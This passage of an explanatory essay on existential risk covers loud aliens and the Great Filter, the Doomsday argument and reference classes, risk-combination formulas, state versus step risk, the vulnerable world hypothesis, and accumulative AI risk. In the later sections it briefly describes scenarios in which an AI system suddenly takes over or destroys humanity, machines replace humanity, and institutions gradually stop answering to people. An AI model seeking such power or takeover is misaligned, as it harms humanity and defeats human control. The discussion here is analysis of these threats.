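Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, start instead from the puzzle of why we are here so early. The chance that a planet completes n hard steps grows as the nth power of the time available. With six hard steps, a planet habitable for ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce a civilisation. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them two thousand times as long, so nearly all advanced life should appear long after today.

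Hanson and colleagues' explanation is that "loud" civilisations will soon fill the universe, and nobody can evolve independently in space that is already controlled. In their model, we don't see these civilisations because they expand at more than half the speed of light. If one had started close enough for its light to have reached us, it would most likely have arrived by now, and we would not be here to see it. Fitting the model to the Earth's history, they estimate that loud civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and that we could meet them in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

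In this model, civilisations are so rare that the nearest loud one is many galaxies away, even if b is not tiny. We should expect even one other civilisation in our galaxy's whole past only if b is below about one in 10,000, and one that is active now only if b is below one in 10 million, assuming that each lasts a million years. Someone who gives humanity a decent chance of spreading should therefore expect radio searches to fail, and a signal from within the galaxy would imply a very low b.

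The model assumes that our date is typical of the dates at which loud civilisations begin, and it depends on small, long-lived stars having planets where advanced life can evolve. If flares and other problems rule out nearly all of those planets, we are not especially early, and we lose the main reason to believe in loud civilisations. Hanson and colleagues reply that life might evolve there in other ways, for instance on planets covered by oceans.

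### Grace's argument for a late filter

Katja Grace argued that the self-indication assumption makes a late filter much more likely. This rule for reasoning about observers weights hypotheses in proportion to how many observers they place in one's own situation. In the example with 10 billion planets, about one civilisation reaches our stage if civilisations rarely arise, while a million do if they arise often but then face a severe filter. Both hypotheses can fit the silence equally well, but the rule multiplies the odds of a late filter by a million. Someone who began 99.9% sure that the filter was behind us would end up about 99.9% sure that it was ahead.

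Sandberg and colleagues' figures do not include this weighting, which would move probability away from rare life and make the figures much less reassuring. Hanson and colleagues note that it also favours a low chance of becoming loud. But the weighting is controversial, and it favours any low value of b, whatever the cause. If civilisations like ours are common, the number of observers in our situation is the same whether nearly all those civilisations live contentedly at home or nearly all die.

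### Perhaps civilisations do not expand

Astronomers have often thought that advanced species stay at home. Hanson quotes Carl Sagan and William Newman, who thought that civilisations either destroy themselves with nuclear weapons or lose their taste for territory and aggression. He replies that social science gives us no reason to expect this change to be so reliable. Even if billions of individuals were content to stay, the descendants of a few who left would fill the galaxy. To prevent this permanently, a world government would have to control reproduction, economic growth and even the spread of ideas.

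Bostrom adds that life on Earth has spread wherever it could, that most resources are in space, and that a civilisation might change its mind after 50,000 years, a delay too short to matter. Even if one never did, a single expansionist civilisation elsewhere would be enough. These replies are strong if the galaxy has had a million civilisations but much weaker if it has had three, since three could easily have stayed at home for unrelated reasons.

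Fear might make civilisations behave more uniformly than contentment would. *Too Damned Quiet?* (Kent 2011) suggests that selection on a cosmic scale may eliminate species that advertise themselves, or that intelligent species may keep quiet for fear of this. If something does hunt down conspicuous civilisations, expansion is itself the hazard, and a cautious civilisation might live for a very long time. Hanson had earlier objected that the hunters would have strong reasons to colonise the systems they visited, because doing so would give them more probes and deny resources to rivals.

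Quiet expansion avoids some of these difficulties because it doesn't require civilisations to stay in their home systems. It also suggests different searches. Davies and Wagner, for example, proposed looking for alien artefacts in detailed images of the Moon. An old probe there would be less discouraging than a radio signal, because it would show that at least one civilisation had survived long enough to send something across interstellar space.

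## The Doomsday argument

The Doomsday argument is an inference about humanity's future from little more than the number of people born so far. If humanity lasts for millions of years and fills the galaxy, people alive today are among the very first who will ever live, whereas our position is fairly ordinary if humanity dies out within a few centuries. According to the argument, this difference is evidence that humanity will die out early.

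In *Anthropic Bias* (2002), Bostrom reports that the physicist Brandon Carter discovered the argument but didn't publish it, and that the philosopher John Leslie first set it out clearly in print, in 1989.

### From a birth rank to a probability

Carter and Leslie's argument has four premises:

1. You should reason as if you were a random member of all the observers who ever actually exist in your reference class. Bostrom calls this the self-sampling assumption.
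2. Your reference class contains every human, past, present and future.
3. You know roughly your birth rank, meaning your place in the order of human births.
4. Before you consider your rank, ordinary evidence about weapons, asteroids and so on gives you a probability for each possible total of human births.

Self-sampling is only a rule for assigning probabilities, and it doesn't require a physical lottery that put you in your century. If N people will ever live, the chance that a random one has your birth rank is 1/N, provided that N is at least your rank.

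Suppose your rank is a little over 100 billion, and humanity's total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. Your rank is then 1,000 times as probable on the smaller total. If ordinary evidence gives the smaller total a 1% chance, Bayes's theorem gives

P(200 billion | your rank) = (0.01 × 1,000) / (0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 91%.

Bostrom uses an estimate of 60 billion for the rank, and *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) uses about 50 billion. Any rank below 200 billion gives the same answer.

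Bostrom compares the reasoning to drawing a ball from one of two identical-looking urns. One holds ten numbered balls and the other a million. If the ball is number 7, you can be 99.999% sure that it came from the small urn, and studying the ball under a microscope wouldn't change that.

Even if the smaller total is correct, humanity need not end this century. With 12 billion people living 80 years each, about 150 million are born every year, so another 100 billion births would take nearly 700 years. Leslie also emphasised that the argument only shifts a probability. Someone who initially gave the smaller total a one-in-a-million chance would raise that to about one in a thousand. People can lower the initial probability by reducing the dangers.

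Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver objected that the method is hardly better than tossing a coin. If 1,000 people ever live, and each guesses that the total is at most twice their own birth rank, 501 are right and 499 are wrong. Bostrom replied that they chose a guess that should be right only slightly more than half the time. If everyone instead guesses that the total is at most thirty times their rank, 967 are right.

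### Gott's version

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a different version in 1993. If you come upon something at a random point in its history, there is a 95% chance that you are in the middle 95% of that history. In that case, its future will last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. Gott saw the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. By his rule, it had a 95% chance of lasting between about ten weeks and 312 more years, and it fell 20 years later.

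If 60 billion people have been born so far, the rule predicts between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion more births. Gott concluded that our chance of colonising the galaxy is at most about one in a billion.

Unlike Leslie, Gott ignores everything we know about a thing except its age. In Bostrom's example, a terrorist who plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight and has the explosives in a truck would be foolish to predict the monument's future from its age. Gott also overlooks that a long-lasting thing is more likely to exist when you happen to look, which is a reason to expect whatever you see to last longer than his rule suggests.

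### A rule that cancels the shift

Under the self-indication assumption, which Grace used to argue for a late filter, your existence favours hypotheses in proportion to how many observers they imply. A history with 200 trillion people has 1,000 times as many places for you to occupy as one with 200 billion. The table applies this rule first, then accounts for your birth rank.

| Total number of people | Ordinary evidence | After self-indication | After adding your birth rank |
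|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion | 1% | 0.001% | 1% |
| 200 trillion | 99% | 99.999% | 99% |

The chance of existing at all is proportional to N, the total number of observers, and the chance of having a particular birth rank is proportional to 1/N, so the two factors cancel whatever figures one starts with. Bostrom traces this reply to a 1992 paper by Dennis Dieks, and *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* makes it the main answer to the Doomsday argument.

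Bostrom rejects the rule because of what it implies when we don't know our rank. He imagines physicists choosing between two theories of the universe, one implying a trillion trillion observers and the other a trillion times as many. They are preparing a simple experiment when a "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, because by the rule the second theory is already about a trillion times more likely. Birth rank can't offset this preference for the second theory, since we know our place among humans but not among all observers in the cosmos. If we began with any nonzero probability that the universe is infinite, the rule would make us certain that it is. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* examines several arguments for self-indication and finds them flawed or inconclusive.

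Brewer and colleagues try to avoid the presumptuous philosopher problem while still counting one's own existence as evidence. They multiply the probability that someone with exactly your memories exists by the probability that, out of all observers, you are that one. Using only the first probability, a prisoner who knew nothing of astronomy could become 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand. Multiplying by the second removes this conclusion. But in the Doomsday case your memories include your birth rank, so only one place in history could be yours. Adding later people therefore doesn't make your existence more likely, and the factor of 1/N remains.

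The same factor would lead the last survivor of a disaster to infer that few people had lived before. Brewer and colleagues accept this but point out that a real survivor would have much stronger evidence about the past than we have about the future.

### The reference class problem

*Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* objects that the argument's conclusion depends critically on who belongs in the reference class. For example, if our descendants settle the galaxy only after putting computers in their brains, they might not count as members, in which case the argument would provide no evidence that they won't settle it.

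Leslie thought that we could choose the class to suit the question, just as someone drawing from an urn can ask about red balls or only about pink ones. Bostrom replies that this leads to contradictions, because different classes can give different probabilities for the same event. Suppose that the people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA will die out exactly when humanity does, and that ordinary evidence gives a 25% chance of this happening by 2100. If it does, 110 billion humans will have lived, 10 billion of whom knew about the discovery. Otherwise another 990 billion people will follow, all of whom know about it. If the class is all humans, the later ending makes it ten times as large, and the 25% rises to 77%. If the class is people who know about the discovery, the later ending makes it a hundred times as large, and the 25% rises to 97%.

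*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) replies that using many classes is harmless if we choose them without bias. It gives the example of a person born at 56° north, who could estimate the size of any number of groups by counting the members born further south. But when we define classes by time, we know only past landmarks, so the classes that come to mind tend to be ones that humanity entered recently. The DNA class looks like a case of this bias.

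Brewer and colleagues would exclude it for another reason, that a class must be at least as large as the group one is asking about. They argue that beyond this point the choice makes no substantive difference, because evidence about a small class fits together with evidence about a larger one. For our species and the genus *Homo*,

(share of *Homo* that is *Homo sapiens*) × (1 / number of *Homo sapiens*) = 1 / number of *Homo*.

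The formula is correct, but the choice of class still seems to affect forecasts of when humanity will end. If the class also includes ten trillion other animals, a number that stays the same no matter when humanity ends, the later ending makes the class only about 10% larger, and the 25% rises to just 27%. Brewer and colleagues themselves observe that broader classes give more optimistic forecasts.

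### Bostrom's reason for setting the argument aside

In his paper on existential risks, Bostrom wrote that the argument may be sound in theory, but some conditions for applying it don't hold in our case. He didn't specify those conditions there. *Anthropic Bias* describes two weaknesses in the argument.

One objection is that birth rank differs from the urn case. Between drawing a ball and reading its number, you can decide how probable each number would be if the urn were small or large. Birth rank has no obvious equivalent, because you would have to know all about today's dangers but have no idea how many people came before you. Bostrom tries to construct such a case by supposing that there may be a million alien species like ours. You wouldn't know your rank among all observers, but you would still know your rank among humans, so you could refuse to treat that rank as random. He concludes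 that, unless someone finds a better example, people who don't find the 1/N probabilities intuitive can reasonably reject them.

The other weakness is the assumption that everyone belongs in one reference class. Bostrom replaces observers with observer-moments, short stretches of a person's experience, and lets different moments have different classes. In his example, a machine tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the machine creates one man with a black beard. If it lands heads, it creates two men in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. Each man spends an hour in the dark and then sees his beard in a mirror.

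Suppose you are one of these men and your beard is black. If all the moments belong to one class, tails is now 67% likely, because a black beard was certain on tails and 50% likely on heads. The Doomsday argument has the same form, with future people corresponding to the white-bearded man. However, Bostrom thinks a man who has seen his beard may belong to a different class from one who hasn't, because they have different information. If your class contains only moments of knowing that one's beard is black, everyone in it has a black beard however the coin landed, so tails stays at 50%. Similarly, if your class contains only people who know that they were born about now, your birth date is no evidence of how many people will come later.

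The reference class can't be arbitrarily narrow. In a big enough universe, a few deluded observers will make almost any given observation. If your class included only moments of experience indistinguishable from your own, your observations couldn't count against a theory on which nearly everyone sees something else. Bostrom allows a range of classes between the extremes and suspects that the choice among them is partly subjective.

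He narrows the class mainly because the wide one leads to strange predictions about ordinary chance events. Suppose we resolve to settle the galaxy if a fair coin lands heads, raising the total number of humans who ever live to 200 trillion, and to let humanity end at 200 billion if it lands tails. If all humans belong to one class, we should be 99.9% sure before the toss that the coin will land tails.

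This is a good reason to distrust the argument, but it doesn't refute it, since someone could still choose the wide class. The argument also keeps much of its effect on someone who only partly doubts it. A person who gives it a 10% chance of being right, and averages the two answers in the original example with that weight, should raise her estimate for the smaller total from 1% to 10%.

### Which hazards the shift affects

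In its simple form, the argument depends only on how many people ever live, so it can't identify what will end humanity. Suppose the 1% chance of an early ending consists of 0.6 percentage points for engineered viruses, 0.3 for nuclear war and 0.1 for asteroids. If each would end humanity after the same total number of people had lived, your birth rank is equally probable whichever is responsible. All three estimates therefore rise about 91-fold, to 55%, 27% and 9%, and their ratios stay the same. The asteroid figure is as hard to believe as the prediction about the coin, because your birth rank doesn't affect the orbits of asteroids.

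The Doomsday argument raises the probabilities of two hazards by the same factor only if both would end humanity at the same total number of births. The factor for a virus that ended humanity at 110 billion births would be ten times as large as the factor for a hazard that ended it at 1.1 trillion.

A small total number of births also doesn't imply an existential catastrophe. A good future might contain few further births if the population fell or people lived for a very long time. And a permanent dictatorship over 12 billion people could produce as many births as a flourishing society of the same size, so the argument would count equally against both. It therefore raises the probability of extinction relative to that of a long stagnation with a large population.

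Successors make a larger difference. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of dying out early without successors, a 49.5% chance of a long future, and a 49.5% chance of early replacement by other beings, such as posthumans or machines. If humanity dies out or is replaced early, 200 billion humans will ever have lived. If it has a long future or is replaced, the total, including any successors, is 200 trillion.

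| Possibility | Before the argument | If successors are in the class | If they are outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early extinction without successors | 1% | 91% | 2% |
| A long human future | 49.5% | 4.5% | 0.1% |
| Early replacement by successors | 49.5% | 4.5% | 97.9% |

If humanity's successors are outside the reference class, the argument predicts replacement and hardly raises the chance of extinction without successors. It can't be used to tell whether the replacement would be a hostile takeover by machines or a welcome transition to posthumanity. If the successors are inside the class, the argument distinguishes between hazards, because extinction by a virus leaves no later observers while a machine takeover may leave trillions.

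### The size of the future as evidence

The Doomsday argument multiplies the odds against a larger future by the ratio of its total population to that of the smaller one. If the two totals are 200 quadrillion and 200 billion people, the odds are multiplied by a million, and a 1% chance of an early ending becomes 99.99%. *The Noonday Argument* (2021) points out that this would count enormously against interstellar travel or any long future, leaving little point in searching for alien civilisations.

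The expected number of people therefore grows much more slowly than the larger possible total. In the original example, that total has a 9% chance after the shift, so the expected number of people who ever live is about 18 trillion. Raising the larger total to 200 quadrillion increases the expected number to only about 20 trillion, because the probability falls almost as fast as the total rises. This matters to anyone who measures a catastrophe by the future lives it would prevent.

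But the mere possibility of a vast future doesn't make an early ending much more likely. If someone initially assigns a 1% probability to a total of 200 billion people ever living, 98% to 200 trillion and 1% to 200 quadrillion, the probability of the early ending after the shift is still about 91%. The shift removes nearly all the probability from the vast future, but that was only 1% to begin with.

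Intermediate totals affect the result more. If she keeps 1% for 200 billion people and divides the rest equally between 2 trillion and 200 trillion, the probability of the early ending rises only to about 17%, and 2 trillion becomes the most likely total, at about 83%. At 150 million births a year, humanity would take more than 12,000 years to reach a total of 2 trillion. The 91% in the original example depends heavily on allowing only two possible totals.

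## How the state of the wider system changes a single risk

Wars, institutions and other inventions can make a hazard more or less dangerous, whereas birth rank and the absence of visible aliens can only change what we believe about it. A virus that doctors would contain within one city in peacetime might kill billions if it escaped during a world war.

### Three defences

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, whose classification follows a disaster through its origin, scaling and endgame, also turn those stages into a formula:

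p = c × g × e.

Here p is the probability that a hazard causes human extinction within some period. It is the product of the chance c that the hazard gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, the chance g that the catastrophe gets past our response and becomes global, and the chance e that the global catastrophe overcomes humanity's resilience and leaves no long-term survivors.

If each factor is 0.1, p is one in a thousand. Suppose institutions then deteriorate, so that inspectors miss more accidents, governments respond more slowly, and fewer places keep food reserves. If this raises each factor by half, to 0.15, p becomes 0.15³, or about 3.4 in a thousand, so the risk more than triples even though the hazard hasn't changed.

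The same deterioration would have a smaller effect on some other hazards. For a large asteroid, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think g is already close to 1, because the damage is global almost at once. If the asteroid is also too large for anyone to deflect, only e can get worse, and the risk rises by half. So we can't apply one multiplier for "bad institutions" to every hazard.

We can also easily underestimate p when we don't know how good the institutions will be. Suppose the three factors will either all be 0.05 or all be 0.15, with equal probability. Then p is the average of 0.05³ and 0.15³, which is 1.75 in a thousand. Multiplying the factors' averages, which are each 0.1, gives only one in a thousand because it ignores that the defences tend to fail together. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues avoid this mistake by defining g and e as the chances of failure *given* that the earlier defences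 have failed. A failure of prevention is evidence that the institutions are bad, so g should be higher than its average.

Some defences protect against more than one hazard, so evidence about one hazard can bear on another. In his interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord suggested that humanity's survival of natural hazards might show some general resilience, which would also help against human-made ones. But it might only show that large asteroids rarely hit the Earth, in which case it gives no reassurance about an engineered virus.

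### Risk factors

A risk factor is a condition that raises the probability of many hazards, by raising c, g or e in the formula, without itself being the disaster. Ord's main example in *The Precipice* is war between great powers, which could lead governments to develop new weapons, take risks with untested technologies and stop cooperating on everything else. He guessed that ruling out such a war this century would remove about a tenth of all existential risk. A tenth of his total of one in six is about 1.7 percentage points, or about seventeen times his estimate for nuclear war as a hazard.

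The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. The smaller one covers catastrophes that nuclear war itself causes, while the larger one also includes, for example, an engineered pandemic that would not have happened in peacetime. They overlap, so adding the 1.7 points to his total would count the same disasters twice. The one-tenth estimate is a guess about how history would differ without a great-power war, which is even harder to check than a guess about the war itself.

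When he wrote the book, Ord thought it almost unthinkable that great powers would fight each other within the decade, but he noted that a century is a long time. He had also expected a clear and present danger to unite people. During Covid-19, that unity lasted only a few months before the response split along existing national and political lines. He suspects that some public health institutions had lost their skills after decades of not needing them. If so, g for pandemics was higher than it looked in 2019, even though nobody had yet seen the defence fail.

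One catastrophe can also be a risk factor for the next. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate this with the deadliest accident in aviation history, the collision of two airliners on a runway in Tenerife. A terrorist attack on another airport had forced planes to divert there, and the congestion prevented them from taxiing on separate routes. Similarly, humanity might survive either a nuclear war or a pandemic, but not a pandemic that began while survivors of the war were still short of food and medicine.

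Some effects raise risk and others lower it. Travel restrictions during a pandemic might weaken resilience by delaying research on a treatment, but they might also hinder terrorists. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave such interactions out of their formula. They regard it as an open question whether it is most effective to work on single hazards, on groups of them, or on the factors behind many.

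### Vulnerability and exposure

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, borrow a different breakdown from the study of ordinary disasters:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

The hazard is the external source of danger, vulnerability is a weakness in human society that lets the hazard cause harm, and exposure is how the two come into contact. An earthquake (the hazard) threatens a city only if the buildings would fall down (vulnerability) and the city is in an earthquake zone (exposure).

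Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how people come to have them. Some are part of being human, such as our need for regular food. Others result from inaction, as when nobody builds a defence against asteroids, or from carelessness, as when the whole world comes to depend on a few staple crops. A few are deliberate. Governments keep nuclear missiles ready to launch as soon as a warning system detects an attack because this strengthens deterrence, even though it makes an accidental war more likely. Liu and colleagues quote the economist Kenneth Boulding, who observed that weapons with no chance of going off would not deter anybody.

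The formula is a guide to what to look for, not a calculation, since they don't give units for vulnerability or exposure. The boundary between the two is also loose. For example, they classify commercial travel networks as a vulnerability to pandemics, but these networks could equally count as exposure. For a few hazards, such as the shutdown of a simulation we live in, they accept that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter.

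Liu and colleagues' approach is most useful for showing how a measure against one hazard can worsen another. Artificial intelligence might improve surveillance enough to catch someone engineering a pandemic. The same system might help a totalitarian government find its opponents, or reveal where a country hides its nuclear weapons, which would make a first strike more tempting. Someone who assessed only the pandemic risk would see only the system's benefit. Liu and colleagues also worry that a simple technical fix, such as more capacity to make vaccines, might give governments an excuse to neglect the institutions that would have to distribute the vaccines.

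### Why probabilities don't simply add

We can add the probabilities of several disasters to get the chance that at least one happens only if no two of them can both happen. For two hazards in general,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

For extinction, it is natural to ask which hazard strikes *first*, since humanity can die out only once. Suppose one hazard has a constant rate of 0.2 per century. If it were the only danger, its chance of striking within a century would be 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%, where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. Let the background risk, meaning the risk from all other hazards, have a rate of 0.8. The chance that the hazard under study strikes first is then its share of the combined rate, multiplied by the chance that anything strikes at all:

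P(strikes first) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8) × (1 − e^(−1)) ≈ 13%.

| | If it were the only danger | Striking first, with both present |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard under study | 18.1% | 12.6% |
| All other hazards | 55.1% | 50.6% |
| Sum | 73.2% | 63.2% |

The chance of extinction in this example is 63.2%, and adding the figures in the left-hand column overstates it by ten percentage points. Eliminating all the other hazards would raise the first one's chance of ending humanity from 12.6% to 18.1%, because no other hazard could cause extinction first. Two researchers can therefore agree about how a hazard works and still give different figures for it, if one expects the rest of the world to be more dangerous or if they are answering different questions. The discrepancy is small at the much lower risks that Ord estimates.

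The probabilities that each hazard will strike first add up to the total risk, so a limit on the total also limits each hazard's share. If the total existential risk this century is one in six and artificial intelligence accounts for one in ten, everything else together can account for only about seven percentage points. The limit can also come from indirect evidence, such as humanity's survival record, which suggests that natural extinction risk is below about 0.1% a century. If volcanoes account for 0.09%, asteroids and all other natural hazards together can account for at most about 0.01%. The record doesn't show how the risk is divided among these hazards, so estimating each share requires studying volcanoes and asteroids directly.

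Risk factors complicate the sum further, because they make hazards more likely to strike together. Suppose each of two hazards has a 2% chance of striking in a peaceful century and a 20% chance in a century with a great war, and there is a 25% chance of such a war. Each hazard then has an overall probability of 6.5%. If they were independent, the chance of both striking would be about 0.4%, but with the shared cause it is about 1%. The chance of at least one striking falls from 12.6% to 12%, because more of the disasters occur in the same centuries. The shared cause therefore matters little if either hazard is enough to end humanity, but it more than doubles the risk if it takes both.

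### Risks of waiting and risks of change

EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with distinguishing two ways risk depends on time. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition, and it accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. For example, unless we learn to deflect asteroids, one is more likely to hit us by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk, or transition risk, comes from moving to a new condition, and a slower move doesn't generally increase it. Developing superintelligence is perhaps the clearest example.

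Reducing one kind of risk often means accepting more of the other. Suppose that developing superintelligence now carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that all other hazards together add 0.1% a year while we wait. Waiting fifty years adds about 5% in state risk, so it is worthwhile only if people use the time to reduce the transition risk from 10% to below about 5.4%. If the other hazards add 1% a year, no reduction in the transition risk could justify waiting that long.

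A new technology can bring both a risky introduction and a permanent risk afterwards, and the second may be larger. Nuclear weapons, for example, remain a danger eighty years after their invention, and that danger rises and falls with international politics. It is therefore too quick to infer, as an EA Forum post does, that most existential risk comes from transitions because most of it is human-made.

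Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket can remain for a long time on the launch pad or in space, but not in between, and hovering to save fuel would only delay the crash. He concludes that we should look for a safe path out of our present condition rather than try to make it last. The comparison assumes that a safe destination exists. Someone who expects each new technology to add another permanent danger would dispute that assumption.

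According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thought the state risks of waiting for artificial intelligence were low compared with the risk of the transition, which was a large part of why he didn't want computer hardware to improve quickly. The notes also record a doubt Kenzi Amodei raised, based on the Great Filter. An expanding superintelligence would probably be visible, so if a filter lies ahead of us, it is more likely to be one of the other dangers, and waiting would be riskier than it looks. However, the evidence for such a filter is weak.

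*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) puts both kinds of risk into an economic model. If the danger depends only on the current level of technology, doubling the speed of progress halves the time spent at each level, and so halves the risk accumulated on the way to any given level. If each new invention instead brings a one-off danger, speed doesn't change the total risk, as long as people are equally careful. A planner in the model decides how much consumption to give up for safety. Risk can then rise at first and fall later, even if every new technology is dangerous in itself, because richer people need extra consumption less and have a more valuable future to protect. In this model, we could be living through a temporary "time of perils". But the model has a single planner who weighs all the dangers, whereas real technologies come from competing companies and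 governments.

The order of inventions matters as well as their speed. In 2002 Bostrom argued that it would be better to develop superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology, because a superintelligence could help design defences against self-replicating machines, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. We would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway.

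For example, suppose that nanotechnology has a 10% chance of causing catastrophe if it comes first but only 2% if a superintelligence is there to help, and that superintelligence has a 15% chance of causing catastrophe whichever comes first. Humanity then has a 76.5% chance of surviving both if nanotechnology comes first, and an 83.3% chance if superintelligence does. The risk from nanotechnology alone changes fivefold depending on whether superintelligence already exists. However, if hurrying to build superintelligence first raises its own risk from 15% to 25%, the chance of surviving both falls to 73.5%, and it is better for nanotechnology to come first. Bostrom's advice therefore depends on how much safer superintelligence would become if people had longer to prepare for it.

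He called the general policy differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect us. For instance, vaccine research would come before research that makes pathogens more dangerous. The policy only requires delaying a dangerous technology until the defence is ready, not banning it for ever.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

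Delaying a dangerous technology cannot give people time to develop a defence if no defence is possible. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that the atomic bomb might have been such a case if it had been easy to make. But a nuclear weapon requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are rare and expensive to produce. He called a discovery that is easy to use, enormously destructive and impossible to defend against a "black ball" in the urn of possible inventions.

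*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) develops this into a claim about civilisation as a whole. According to the hypothesis, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably prevent small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes, there is no reliable way to solve problems that require global cooperation, and people's motives vary so much that some would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

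Varied motives matter more as more people gain access to a weapon. If a hundred people could make it and each had a one in a million chance of using it in a given year, the annual risk would be 0.01%. If a million people could make it, the annual risk would be 63%. If language models enable many more people to make engineered pathogens, as Ord fears, the long period in which only a few experts knew how is poor evidence of safety.

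Besides weapons that individuals could use, Bostrom's black balls include technologies that would give states a strong reason to attack first, technologies that would lead many people each to do a little harm that adds up to a disaster, and technologies that would be dangerous in ways nobody suspected. "Devastation" here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global production that lasts for over a decade. Civilisation might recover from either, so the hypothesis could be true without an existential catastrophe being likely. Bostrom claimed only that it would be unreasonable to be very confident that the hypothesis is false.

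The most controversial part is the remedy. Bostrom thought that stabilising the world against a weapon that individuals can make at home might require real-time surveillance of everyone, perhaps even before anyone invents the weapon. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objects that this reasoning lets a small chance of catastrophe outweigh political liberty and the technological progress that liberty makes possible.

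*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* also makes a more practical objection, that surveillance is neither necessary nor sufficient even if such weapons exist. Vaccines, drugs and protective equipment can defend people against a pathogen without anyone watching them, and a government that can see everything may have little interest in preventing pandemics. The point about vaccines is persuasive for some pathogens, but Bostrom defined a black ball as something with no effective defence, so it is an argument that such weapons are rarer than he feared. The point about governments is harder to answer, because a government able to watch everyone may not use that power well.

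Bostrom acknowledged in 2013 that global surveillance would itself create serious existential risks, such as permanent stagnation under a repressive regime. If surveillance reduced the risk from home-made weapons from 10% to 2% but brought a 9% risk of permanent tyranny, it would leave humanity slightly worse off. Anyone who assesses only the risk from weapons will miss this, because the two risks fall in different outcome classes.

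### Slow, accumulating failure

Most of the hazards discussed so far involve a recognisable disaster. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls such risks decisive and contrasts them with accumulative ones. In the usual decisive scenario, an extremely capable AI system takes over or destroys humanity relatively suddenly. In an accumulative scenario, many smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, insecure computer systems and economic disruption, gradually weaken society until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

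A shock can become more dangerous without becoming more frequent. Suppose a shock such as a financial crisis or a large cyberattack has a 5% chance of happening each year. If the chance that it causes permanent collapse when it happens grows from 0.1% to 10% as society weakens, the annual risk of collapse rises from 0.005% to 0.5%. Someone who only counted the shocks would miss this increase. Society's survival of earlier shocks would look reassuring, even though society was stronger then.

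Liu and colleagues call such outcomes "boring apocalypses". They cite historical research suggesting that civilisations have collapsed through slow, complex interactions, and that small shocks can bring down an already fragile system. They also list effects of AI, including unemployment and automated propaganda, that would not be catastrophic on their own but might destroy the trust that countries need to deal with other dangers. These harms would raise g or e for hazards unrelated to AI.

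In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how humanity could slowly and permanently lose the ability to decide its own future, without a final shock or any single system seizing control. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and create. If AI does these things better and more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want. For instance, a strike puts less pressure on a government that raises its revenue from machines. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder to keep in another, because people who no longer matter to the economy have less power to defend their political rights. Each step might look like an ordinary improvement in efficiency.

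A common objection is that slow problems leave time to correct them. People have responded to pollution, dangerous working conditions and financial crises, though often late. An argument that gradual harms would become existential has to explain why such corrections would stop working. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the loss of influence would weaken the institutions that make corrections. The general accumulative scenario has a less specific answer, since many harms could add up for a while and then level off.

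Another objection is that people might keep control by owning the machines, or by using AI advisers that warn them in time and help them organise. Ownership would have to be widespread and secure, and the advisers would have to serve their users faithfully. If only a few people owned the machines, most of humanity could be powerless even though some humans remained in charge. Historical evidence helps little here because no past society could function without most of its people.

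One can also describe most accumulative scenarios as a risk factor followed by a decisive event. The usual list of hazards then covers them, but the probabilities of those hazards have to rise as society weakens. Gradual disempowerment doesn't fit this description, because there may be no decisive event to assign a probability to. It needs its own entry, and anyone who adds one has to avoid counting the same weakened institutions again under every other hazard.

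### Competition between AI developers

The race to develop AI is a current example of a risk factor, rather than a disaster in itself. It can make several disasters more likely because developers may neglect safety to finish first.

Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. If these chances are independent, the total chance of a catastrophe is about 9.6%. If one developer stops, the total falls to 7.8%. But if the other four then hurry to take its place, and the risk from each rises to 2.5%, the total returns to 9.6%. If all five slow down enough to halve their risks, the total falls to 4.9%. A developer who cares only about safety might therefore refuse to stop alone but still be eager for everyone to slow down.

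Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, describes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* the precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's precautions now depend partly on how fast other companies are moving, so nobody can estimate the risk from its models by studying those models alone.

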